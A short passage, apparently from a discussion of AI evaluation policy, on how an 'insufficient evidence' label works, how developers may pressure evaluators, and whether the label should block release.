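The evaluator has to use the "insufficient evidence" label honestly, though, and a developer that wants a clean report will press the evaluator not to. The label's effect also depends on whether it blocks release. If it does, the developer has a strong reason to provide the missing access. If it doesn't, a developer with something to hide would be content with that finding.
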